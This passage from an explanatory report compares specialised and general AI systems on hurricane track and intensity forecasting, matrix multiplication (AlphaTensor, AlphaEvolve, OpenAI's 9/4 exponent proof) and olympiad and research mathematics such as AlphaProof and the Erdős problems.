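Every six hours, the Center forecasts the position of a storm's centre and its maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, analysts reconstruct each storm's "best track" from the available observations. The track error is the distance between the forecast and best-track positions, and the intensity error is the difference in wind speed.

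In their *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) compare models on identical sets of forecasts. They count only guidance that forecasters could have had in time. If a model finishes too late, they use its previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position and strength. They also calculate skill, which allows for how hard the season was:

skill = 100 × (*e*_b − *e*_f) / *e*_b

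Here *e*_f is the forecast's error and *e*_b is the error of a simple baseline based only on the storm's recent behaviour and what past storms did. In 2025 the official two-day track forecasts for the Atlantic were off by 53.4 nautical miles on average, with a skill of 72%, so the baseline's average error was about 190 nautical miles.

Their report covers DeepMind's first season. Lowry published a comparison for the second season in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), using data from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center.

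| Period and region | Track | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Atlantic | DeepMind slightly better than the official forecast from 12 hours to three days | About level at most times; official forecast better at 12 hours and four days |
| 2025, eastern Pacific | DeepMind better from two to five days | DeepMind the best single model up to two days; regional hurricane models better after that |
| 2026 to 6 September, Atlantic and Pacific | DeepMind up to 30% better, at five days | About level with the official forecast |

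Official five-day track forecasts for the Atlantic had an average error of 162 nautical miles (300 kilometres) in 2025. A 30% improvement would cut that by about 90 kilometres, enough to change which towns should prepare.

The 2026 figure probably reflects Pacific storms more than Atlantic ones. The first Atlantic hurricane of the year, Isaias, formed in October, after Lowry's comparison. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports that the Atlantic season ended with only that hurricane, compared with ten in the eastern Pacific. DeepMind's lead at longer range was also clearer in the eastern Pacific in 2025.

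The people who scored the forecasts were not entirely independent, since Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez all co-authored DeepMind's *Nature* paper. This matters less than it would in most fields, because the record of a storm's path, called the best track, is public and others can repeat the calculation. The best track involves some judgement and can differ from a storm's momentary position by five to ten miles, but that is small compared with the error in a five-day forecast.

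Average error also doesn't measure consistency. In September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii, were the most accurate overall, but they jumped back and forth between runs. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin thought it settled on the right track sooner. Officials can't easily reverse an evacuation every six hours, so the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadier forecasts, which makes the official forecast useful even where its average error is larger.

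### Checking by the weather itself

A five-day forecast can be checked in five days. Each new forecast is a held-out test because no model could have been trained on weather that hadn't happened yet. CASP, a comparable test for protein researchers, takes place every two years.

The Center issued 538 forecasts across its two regions in 2025, but they amount to fewer independent tests because forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share their errors. The Atlantic's 240 forecasts covered only 13 named storms, so a model could look better than it is in a single season by chance. Lowry found DeepMind ahead of the official track forecasts at most lead times for a second year, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

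Frequent checking has allowed forecasters to adopt a model they can't explain. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that this "makes us a little uncomfortable". The model's past accuracy helps forecasters judge how often to trust it, but does little to help them predict which storms it will get wrong.

### Rare storms and the need for physics

Intensity is still harder than track for learned models to forecast. The European Centre's AI model had such large intensity errors in 2025 that Lowry judged it worse than using the averages of past storms. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, report that AI models persistently underestimate storm strength. Their correction cut the European model's intensity error to about a third in tests on 2025 storms, though so far it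 works only for single forecasts, not ensembles. DeepMind's model does much better on intensity, but for Isaias it was less accurate than the Center's blended forecast, even though it led on track.

The most dangerous cases, in which a storm intensifies rapidly, are relatively rare. Forecasters define rapid intensification as a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's maximum wind within 24 hours. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, accounting for about a tenth of all forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the official forecasts detected more of these episodes than the models did from 2023 to 2025. DeepMind's model was available only from mid-2025, so this result is only weak evidence of how well it detects them.

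DeepMind's model predicted both the rapid intensification and the landfall of Hurricane Melissa, which Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) calls the strongest storm ever to hit Jamaica. This is the best evidence that the model can handle extremes, but one success doesn't establish how often it would succeed. A warming climate may also produce storms unlike any in the record. The equations of physics still apply to such storms, but patterns learned from past storms may not. Keivan's three-body networks failed in a similar way on a simple arrangement unlike those they had trained on.

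Learned models also depend on the physics-based models they outperform. Physics-based models helped produce the reanalysis used in training, and they are part of the data assimilation that supplies each day's starting state. Alet and colleagues take data assimilation "as a given". If weather services stopped doing it, DeepMind's model would have no starting state. The network replaces only the step that predicts tomorrow's weather from today's.

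The two kinds of model also make different errors, which is a reason to combine them. HCCA, which blends several models and corrects for their known biases, was the leading intensity guidance in Lowry's 2026 comparison. In 2026 the Center added DeepMind's model to some of its blends.

### Why a general language model has not taken over

DeepMind's results show that a specialized network can beat physics-based and statistical models. The comparisons by Lowry and by Cangialosi and colleagues include no language model, so they don't show how a general model would perform on the same task.

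A general-purpose AI model would probably forecast weather badly without specialist tools. One snapshot of the atmosphere would take at least 87 million tokens to write out as text, and a forecast needs sixty snapshots. The useful information is in measurements, and very little of it has been written down in words. Longer reasoning doesn't obviously help either. A reasoning model could write a simulation from the known equations, but weather services already have excellent simulations, and machine-learned weather models predict hurricane tracks better than those do.

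A general agent could run a specialist weather model instead, as Claude did with ESMFold2 when it designed proteins. DeepMind has released its weather-model code and trained networks, including a small version that runs on a single chip in a free online notebook. An agent could get a forecast this way and explain it to a local official, but the accuracy would come from the specialist model.

There is less evidence about what general models already do for hurricane forecasters. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says AI could help forecasters sift through vast amounts of data, a task that might suit a language model. He describes this as a possibility, while the weather models are already in use. Programming is another likely use, since a general model could now speed up DeepMind's weather code, as one has already done for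 biology software.

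## Faster matrix multiplication by three kinds of system

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example when they draw graphics or run neural networks. Since 2022, researchers have looked for faster methods with three kinds of system: a model built for the task, a language model guided by an expert-written scoring program, and a general reasoning model. This work needs no weather records or laboratory measurements, so a general model isn't limited by the shortage of data that holds it back in forecasting.

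### Strassen's method and the exponent

Suppose the first matrix has rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), and the second has rows (*e*, *f*) and (*g*, *h*). The school method computes the four entries of the product as *ae* + *bg*, *af* + *bh*, *ce* + *dg* and *cf* + *dh*, which takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that nobody could use fewer, as Quanta Magazine (2021) recounts, and instead found a way to do it with seven:

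*m*₁ = (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*), *m*₂ = (*c* + *d*)*e*, *m*₃ = *a*(*f* − *h*), *m*₄ = *d*(*g* − *e*), *m*₅ = (*a* + *b*)*h*, *m*₆ = (*c* − *a*)(*e* + *f*), *m*₇ = (*b* − *d*)(*g* + *h*)

The top row of the product is *m*₁ + *m*₄ − *m*₅ + *m*₇ and *m*₃ + *m*₅. The bottom row is *m*₂ + *m*₄ and *m*₁ − *m*₂ + *m*₃ + *m*₆. For example, *m*₃ + *m*₅ = *af* − *ah* + *ah* + *bh* = *af* + *bh*, which is the correct top-right entry.

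Strassen's method uses 18 additions and subtractions where the school method uses four, so it saves no work on a single pair of small matrices. It saves work on large matrices when used recursively. The letters can stand for blocks of numbers, such as the four 512-by-512 quarters of a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix, and adding two blocks takes much less computation than multiplying them. Each of the seven block products can use the same method on smaller blocks, and after ten levels only single numbers are left. For the whole calculation, the school method needs 8¹⁰ multiplications, or about 1.07 billion, and Strassen's needs 7¹⁰, or about 282 million.

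For matrices with *n* rows and columns, the school method takes *n*³ multiplications and Strassen's takes *n* to the power log₂ 7 (about 2.807). In general, a scheme that multiplies *k*-by-*k* matrices with *R* multiplications gives an exponent of log*ₖ* *R*. The scheme must keep the factors in order, because order matters when the factors are blocks.

The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the greatest lower bound of all numbers τ for which some method multiplies *n*-by-*n* matrices in at most a constant times *n*^τ arithmetic operations. It can't be less than 2, because the product has *n*² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026).

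### AlphaTensor's game

AlphaTensor is a purpose-built Google DeepMind system that looks for schemes like Strassen's by playing a game. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes the board as a three-dimensional table of numbers. For 4-by-4 matrices, the table has 16 × 16 × 16 cells, one for each combination of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry from their product. A cell contains 1 if multiplying the first two entries contributes to the third, and 0 otherwise.

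Each multiplication in a scheme like Strassen's corresponds to a pattern in this table. Three lists of numbers, *u*, *v* and *w*, record which entries of the first matrix to add up, which entries of the second to add up, and where to use the result. The pattern has the value *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ*w*ₖ in cell (*i*, *j*, *k*). The player subtracts one pattern from the table on each move, and the game ends when every cell is zero. The subtracted patterns add up to the original table, so any finished game gives a correct multiplication method. The player loses one point per move, so the highest-scoring game gives the method with the fewest multiplications.

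The game is difficult because, in most cases of interest, the player has more than a trillion possible moves at each turn, compared with hundreds in Go. AlphaTensor uses a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate how many more moves the game will take, and a search program explores the suggestions.

The designers built a good deal of knowledge about the problem into AlphaTensor. Its network ignores the order of rows and columns in the table, because reordering them doesn't change the number of patterns needed. AlphaTensor also plays the same game in about 100,000 equivalent forms, and a solution to any of them can be converted into a solution to the original. The team made 5 million solved examples for training by building tables from random patterns, which is much easier than breaking a table into patterns. Training on a mixture of these examples and real games worked much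 better than training on either alone. Training took about a week.

For 4-by-4 matrices, using Strassen's method twice takes 7² = 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method with 47, which gives an exponent just under 2.778, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2. Every number there is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, so terms can cancel that would not cancel among ordinary numbers. In ordinary arithmetic AlphaTensor did no better than 49 for this size, though it improved the records for several others. For example, it multiplied a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 one with 76 multiplications, down from 80.

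### AlphaEvolve and the expert-written scorer

AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, uses the loop described earlier, in which a general language model proposes programs and an expert-written program scores them. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as evolutionary. The system keeps scored programs in a database and shows some of the better ones to the language model, which proposes changes to their code.

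The evolved programs searched for multiplication methods. The researchers began with a standard search program, which gradually adjusts the numbers in the lists *u*, *v* and *w* until the patterns nearly add up to the table. The scorer ran each new version from several random starting points. It recorded the lowest number of multiplications reached and how often the program reached that number. It also rounded the numbers in the lists to whole or half values, so that only exactly correct methods counted.

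Over fifteen rounds of changes, the language models made the search program much better. For example, they added random noise to help the search escape dead ends and a penalty for numbers far from whole or half values. The program found a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers (those involving the square root of −1) with 48 multiplications, which gives an exponent of log₄ 48, about 2.792. In the 56 years since Strassen's work, the only methods that used fewer than 49 multiplications and could be applied recursively had been for special systems such as arithmetic modulo 2.

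*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that, across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 14 and matched it for 38. A system built around general language models thus went further than AlphaTensor on the problem AlphaTensor was designed for. AlphaTensor's method uses 47 multiplications and AlphaEvolve's uses 48, but the two work in different kinds of arithmetic, so neither replaces the other. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performed better with a better language model inside it, so it can benefit from progress in general models without being redesigned.

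### OpenAI's proof that the exponent is 9/4

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from what its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls an internal frontier model. Progress on the matrix multiplication exponent had been slow until then. François Le Gall, a computer scientist at Nagoya University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that gains since 1987 had been small and extremely difficult to obtain. The best upper bound was 2.371177 in August 2026, and the model lowered it to 2.258 in late September and to 9/4 (2.25) in a paper dated 2 October.

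The October proof relied on the asymptotic spectrum, a theory that Strassen published in the 1980s for comparing how much computation different multiplication problems require. The proof showed that fast methods exist but did not give one. Explicit methods soon came from mathematicians including Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*.

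Pass generalised a step in OpenAI's proof that saves work when multiplying polynomials. Take a polynomial *A* and four others, *P*₁ to *P*₄, each with two coefficients, such as 3 + 2*z*. Finding *AP*₁, *AP*₂, *AP*₃ and *AP*₄ seems to need four multiplications, but three are enough. Multiply *A* by *P*₁ − *zP*₂, by *P*₂ − *zP*₃ and by *P*₃ − *zP*₄, then shift the results by powers of *z* and add them:

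*A*(*P*₁ − *zP*₂) + *zA*(*P*₂ − *zP*₃) + *z*²*A*(*P*₃ − *zP*₄) = *AP*₁ − *z*³*AP*₄

The middle terms cancel. *AP*₁ has no power of *z* above *z*², and *z*³*AP*₄ has none below *z*³, so the terms of the sum up to *z*² give *AP*₁. Subtraction then gives the other three products in turn.

This doesn't yet save anything, because each combined polynomial has three coefficients where the originals had two. But a longer chain leaves a gap of zeros between the two surviving terms, and Pass fits part of another product into the gap without making the combined polynomials any longer. A chain of *c* multiplications then gives *c* + 2 results. Using the trick in many variables at once multiplies the saving. Further steps turn it into a recipe like Strassen's for blocks of a fixed, very large size. The method can reach any exponent above

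(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*)

With *c* = 10 this is about 2.367, which beats the August record. With *c* = 100 it is about 2.261. As *c* grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the expression approaches 9/4.

Maier reports that Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam showed that this kind of argument can't go below 9/4, though a different argument might still have done so. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page paper proving that no method can go below 9/4, which settled the exponent at exactly that value.

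The November proof works by contradiction. It assumes that some method has an exponent below 9/4, then shows how to use that method to repeatedly shrink a network of simple calculations that tests whether the items in a list are all different. Companion papers establish a minimum size for such networks, and repeated shrinking would take the network below that minimum, so the method can't exist. The proof checker Lean has confirmed the value of the exponent.

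### Small cases and the exponent

AlphaTensor and the 2025 version of AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply matrices of particular small sizes using the fewest multiplications, while OpenAI's model determined how the number of operations grows as matrices become arbitrarily large.

| Method or result | What it establishes | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 4-by-4 matrices in 64 multiplications | 3 |
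| Strassen, used twice | 4-by-4 matrices in 49 | 2.807 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 4-by-4 complex matrices in 48 | 2.792 |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 4-by-4 matrices in 47, modulo 2 only | 2.778 |
| AlphaEvolve and experts, August 2026 | Upper bound for very large matrices | 2.371177 |
| OpenAI's model, November 2026 | Exact value for very large matrices | 2.25 |

The last column is not a fair ranking of the systems. Theorists had exponents near 2.37 before AlphaTensor. Fawzi and colleagues wanted explicit methods that people could use, which the theoretical work did not provide, and were not trying to beat those exponents.

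The exact exponent also puts only a weak limit on the number of multiplications needed for small matrices. A recursive 4-by-4 method with 22 multiplications would have an exponent below 9/4, so OpenAI's theorem rules it out. But the theorem doesn't show where between 23 and 48 the true minimum lies. The minimum is unknown even for 3-by-3 matrices, for which AlphaEvolve only matched the known method with 23 multiplications.

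The August 2026 result allows a closer comparison, because AlphaEvolve and OpenAI's model were both used to lower the same upper bound. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) starts from the laser method, the technique behind every improvement of the previous forty years. The laser method turns the search for a better bound into an optimisation problem, and any valid solution proves a bound. The researchers reformulated the problem so that they could adjust about 7 million numbers instead of 25,000. This and a new optimisation program lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the program, which brought the total reduction to 0.000162. OpenAI's model lowered the bound by a further 0.121, roughly 750 times as much.

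AlphaEvolve improved a search within a framework that people had chosen, while OpenAI's model started from polynomial multiplication and abandoned the laser method. A scorer can reward a slightly better solution within a known framework, but it's much harder to write one that rewards a promising new framework. The lower bound is even harder to approach with a scorer, because finding good methods doesn't prove that no better one exists.

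The comparison is a limited test of the two routes. AlphaEvolve's 2025 results came from Gemini 2.0 models, which were far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so OpenAI's advantage may come partly from a newer model rather than from working without a scorer. OpenAI's results also do not show that its model would do better than AlphaEvolve on the 4-by-4 case.

### What people supplied

AlphaTensor needed the most design work. People had to turn the problem into a game, choose which numbers the patterns could contain, and design a suitable network and training examples. They didn't give it Strassen's or any other known method to copy, and it rediscovered several.

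AlphaEvolve moved the specialist work from the network to the starting program and the scorer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes subject experts spending many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions. For some matrix sizes, Novikov and colleagues got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program, though AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method without this help.

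OpenAI's model needed much less preparation for each problem. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to the company, most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. They used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. These figures cover the whole collection, so the matrix proofs may have taken more. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, so the published successes don't show how often a single prompt is enough.

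The model could also build on decades of mathematics, including Strassen's theory. AlphaTensor's designers had to express their knowledge as rules and network structure, but a language model can learn such theory from papers. In mathematics, unlike in weather forecasting, much of what a researcher needs is already written down.

### Speed on real computers

An exponent leaves out the constant that multiplies *n*^ω. If a method with exponent 2.25 had a constant of one million and Strassen's had a constant of one, the new method would need fewer operations only for matrices with more than about 60 billion rows. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", a term for methods whose constants are too large for any practical use.

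The earlier systems have done more for practical speed. Fawzi and colleagues changed AlphaTensor's reward to include the time a method took on a particular chip. The resulting methods used as many multiplications as Strassen's but ran faster on 8,192-by-8,192 matrices, because the chip could combine their steps more efficiently. A method tuned for one chip did less well on another. AlphaEvolve improved the matrix-multiplication code that Google uses to train its language models, including the ones AlphaEvolve itself uses. In both cases the scorer could time the program, so no proof was needed.

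## Olympiad problems, from AlphaProof to general reasoning models

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students write proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, over two 4.5-hour sessions. As with matrix multiplication, Google DeepMind built a specialised system first and general reasoning models followed. In 2024, AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, and a companion system for geometry together scored one point short of a gold medal. General models reached gold a year later with proofs in ordinary language.

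### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

People write Lean proofs as a series of commands called tactics. After each tactic, Lean shows what remains to be proved. Suppose the goal is to show that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*. One tactic can split this into two goals, for even and odd *n*. Further tactics do the algebra for each, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. The choice of tactics is practically unlimited, because a tactic can contain a formula that the prover has to invent.

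*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which is modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. As in AlphaTensor, a neural network proposes moves (here, tactics), each with a probability, and estimates how much work is left. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, DeepMind first trained this network as a language model on code and mathematical text, then on tactics from proofs people had written in Lean.

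The network's first suggestion is often wrong, so AlphaProof explores a tree of possible proofs in which each branch is a tactic. It chooses branches with a formula similar to AlphaZero's, which favours the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *p* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average result found so far along the branch, and *p* is the probability the network assigned to that branch. The search has visited the current state *N* times and followed this branch *n* times. The value *c* is a constant. Suppose *N* is 100 and *c* is 1. A tactic with probability 0.5 that the search has followed 49 times gets a bonus of 0.1. An untried tactic with probability 0.05 gets a bonus of 0.5, so the search will soon try it unless the first tactic has had much better results.

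Lean runs each tactic and rejects any that don't work. When a tactic splits the goal into several, AlphaProof has to prove all of them and starts with the one that looks hardest. After each successful search, the training program adjusts the network so that it assigns higher probability to the tactics in that proof and estimates the remaining work more accurately. The improved network can then find harder proofs to learn from.

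### Eighty million statements and training on variants

This training needs far more Lean statements than people have written, so DeepMind adapted its general language model, Gemini, to translate about one million problems from ordinary language. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that this produced about 80 million formal statements, or roughly 80 per problem. A mistranslation is still useful, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove any precise statement. For example, leaving out the word "positive" may make a statement false, but AlphaProof can still practise by disproving it. Training favoured statements that AlphaProof had not yet solved or had solved only sometimes.

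For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again on the problem itself, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. A language model writes variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and versions with slightly different assumptions. DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave examples such as trying the statement only for even numbers or for numbers below some limit (reported in Rute, 2024). AlphaProof trains on millions of these variants along with the original, and by proving the easier ones it can learn steps that the original needs.

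### The 2024 result

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a score of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five students solved. It solved neither of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand. One solution took minutes, but others took up to three days, far longer than the students had.

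AlphaProof also relied on a general model for candidate answers, not just for training data. Several problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as all the pairs of numbers with some property. According to a passage from Hubert and colleagues quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), the public model Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers and guessed correctly on every problem that needed one.

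Lean's mathematical library had little olympiad-style plane geometry, so DeepMind gave the 2024 geometry problem to AlphaGeometry 2. Its engine works out the consequences of a diagram from fixed geometric rules, and a language model suggests extra points or lines that might help the engine finish the proof. In this case, one added point created several pairs of similar triangles, and the system found a proof within 19 seconds of receiving the formal statement. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the system solved 84% of the olympiad's geometry problems from the past 25 years, compared with 54% for its predecessor.

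The language model may contribute less than the engine. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), a solver that added points at random solved 25 of 30 past problems, about as many as the first AlphaGeometry. Better rules for choosing the points raised the total to 28. In a field as narrow as olympiad geometry, rules written by experts can solve most problems.

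### Gold in 2025 and perfect scores in 2026

The later systems are often described as general, but they differed in how much preparation they had for the contest.

| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Built for formal proof and geometry |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | General model with extra mathematical training and contest advice |
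| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | General reasoning model, according to OpenAI |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | Agent tuned for the contest |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Lightest language model in a family with various uses |

Gemini Deep Think read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. It could explore several possible solutions at once and combine them. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, explain that DeepMind prepared this version of the general model for mathematics with further reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data. DeepMind also gave it access to a curated collection of good solutions and included general tips for olympiad problems in its instructions.

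Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI's model solved the same five and failed on the same sixth problem. OpenAI published less about how it had prepared the model, so it is harder to assess whether the label "general" fits.

*MathArena* (2025) found that public models scored below 40% on the 2025 problems that summer, while the two gold-level systems scored 83%. Extra mathematical training may explain part of the gap, but newer models and more computation may too. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that public models had already shown the potential that Deep Think realised. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had solved one of the problems when allowed four attempts.

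A language model can also gain a lot from the software around it. *MaxProof* describes how the Chinese company MiniMax took its model M3 past the gold threshold on the 2025 problems. The company trained a verifier to judge written proofs, taught the model to refine its attempts, and ran an evolutionary search over candidate proofs. None of this used Lean, but much of it was specific to proving theorems.

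Specialised formal provers had also improved. Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed-Prover each solved five of the six 2025 problems with proofs that a program could check. So general models had beaten AlphaProof's 2024 score, but had not clearly beaten the best formal provers of 2025.

In 2026 the two perfect scores came from quite different systems. 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, stresses that Huawei entered an agent optimised for the contest rather than a general model. The agent restated problems in formal terms, rechecked intermediate results and used outside tools for algebra and geometric drawing. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, entered a language model that it has promised to release openly.

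Both companies received the problems after the students had finished, and they had to answer within a time limit. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that only seven of the 666 students got full marks. In an informal test, the investor Deedy Das later gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, and reported 42 points for each. Axiom Math specialises in machine-checked proof and the other three make general models, so the olympiad is probably now too easy to be a useful comparison of the two routes.

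### AlphaProof Nexus and open problems

Research problems are a harder test, because nobody knows whether a short proof exists. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a larger system that includes AlphaProof as one tool. In the basic version, the general model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a Lean proof and repeatedly revises it using Lean's error messages. The full version can also use AlphaProof to fill gaps, and it keeps a collection of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model ranks these by how promising they look, because Lean can only check whether a proof is complete.

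The team ran the full version on 353 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each, not counting the cost of the failures. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Gemini had selected the 492 conjectures partly for their suitability for automated proof, and most had probably received little attention, according to *OEIS Open* (2026).

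One of the nine Erdős problems shows how the two models worked together. Let *A* be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and *B* the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question was whether the sums of a member of *A* and a member of *B* make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to any point. The largest member of *A* below 3*ᵐ* is about half of 3*ᵐ*, and the largest member of *B* below 4*ᵏ* is about a third of 4*ᵏ*. So where 3*ᵐ* and 4*ᵏ* nearly coincide, no sum lies between about five-sixths of that value and the value itself. Repeating this kind of argument at many scales shows that the share falls arbitrarily close to zero at some points, so the answer is no.

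In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, Gemini divided the proof into four parts, and AlphaProof proved three. Gemini classified the fourth as too large and broke it into smaller statements about where the powers nearly coincide and where the gaps fall. AlphaProof then proved them all.

Afterwards the team ran simpler versions on the same nine problems. The basic version, without AlphaProof, solved all of them. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic version with smaller Gemini models solved any, so the strength of the general model seems to have mattered most. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, including the one about *A* and *B*, but cost roughly twice as much on the others.

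This comparison is limited because the team chose the nine problems that the full version had already solved, so the results don't show how the basic version would have done on all 353. When AlphaProof ran by itself, it also used only tree search, apparently without the days of training on problem variants that it had used at the olympiad. Even so, a general model with a proof checker could replace a strikingly large part of a specialised system.

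Formal provers have continued to find new results. The system in *h1* (2026) proved eight open statements from the public collection that also supplied the Erdős problems, though two of them were corrected first. One proof shows that a certain highly entangled quantum state of nine particles exists.

General models have also worked on Erdős problems without Lean. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes how GPT-5 helped find published solutions to ten problems that a public database had not marked as solved. In December 2025 DeepMind reported that Aletheia, an agent based on Gemini Deep Think, had gone through 700 problems, solving four open ones by itself and helping identify existing solutions to nine others. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, since most of the 13 solutions were found in the literature.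 Human experts had to judge Aletheia's proofs. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that a separate system later translated one of them into Lean.

### The unit-distance and Jacobian conjectures

In 2026 general models settled two much better-known questions. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid can produce many such pairs. For example, a circle of radius √65 around a grid point passes through 16 other grid points, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until that radius equals one unit gives most points in a large grid 16 neighbours at unit distance. Larger grids have room for circles that pass through more points, so the number of pairs can grow slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1+δ) once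 *n* was large enough.

An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with more than *n*^(1+δ) such pairs. The proof drew on algebraic number theory, as *Quo Vadis?* (2026) notes. Mathematicians including Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers checked and simplified the proof, and Gowers judged it worthy of the strongest journals, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

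The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions built from polynomials that move points around in space. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a function stretches or squeezes space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function can always undo the movement. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used the general model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reproduces the function, which sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

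(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But it sends both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) to (0, 2, 0), so the result doesn't determine the starting point. School algebra is enough to check this. The counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions but doesn't settle it in two.

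A counterexample can be correct without explaining much. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about why it works. The unit-distance proof gave mathematicians more to build on because it connected that problem to another field.

### Whether general models overtook AlphaProof or absorbed it

General models have overtaken AlphaProof as a standalone program. One of them, using Lean, solved nine Erdős problems, none of which AlphaProof solved. AlphaProof's main training method, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, is now common in general models, and DeepMind included theorem-proving data in Deep Think's training.

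The method probably developed in parallel in AlphaProof and general models. OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, in September 2024, less than two months after DeepMind announced AlphaProof's result. The two also learn from different rewards. A program that checks only a final answer can reward a correct answer reached by bad reasoning, and a trained verifier like MiniMax's can be fooled. AlphaProof avoids both problems because Lean checks its proofs strictly.

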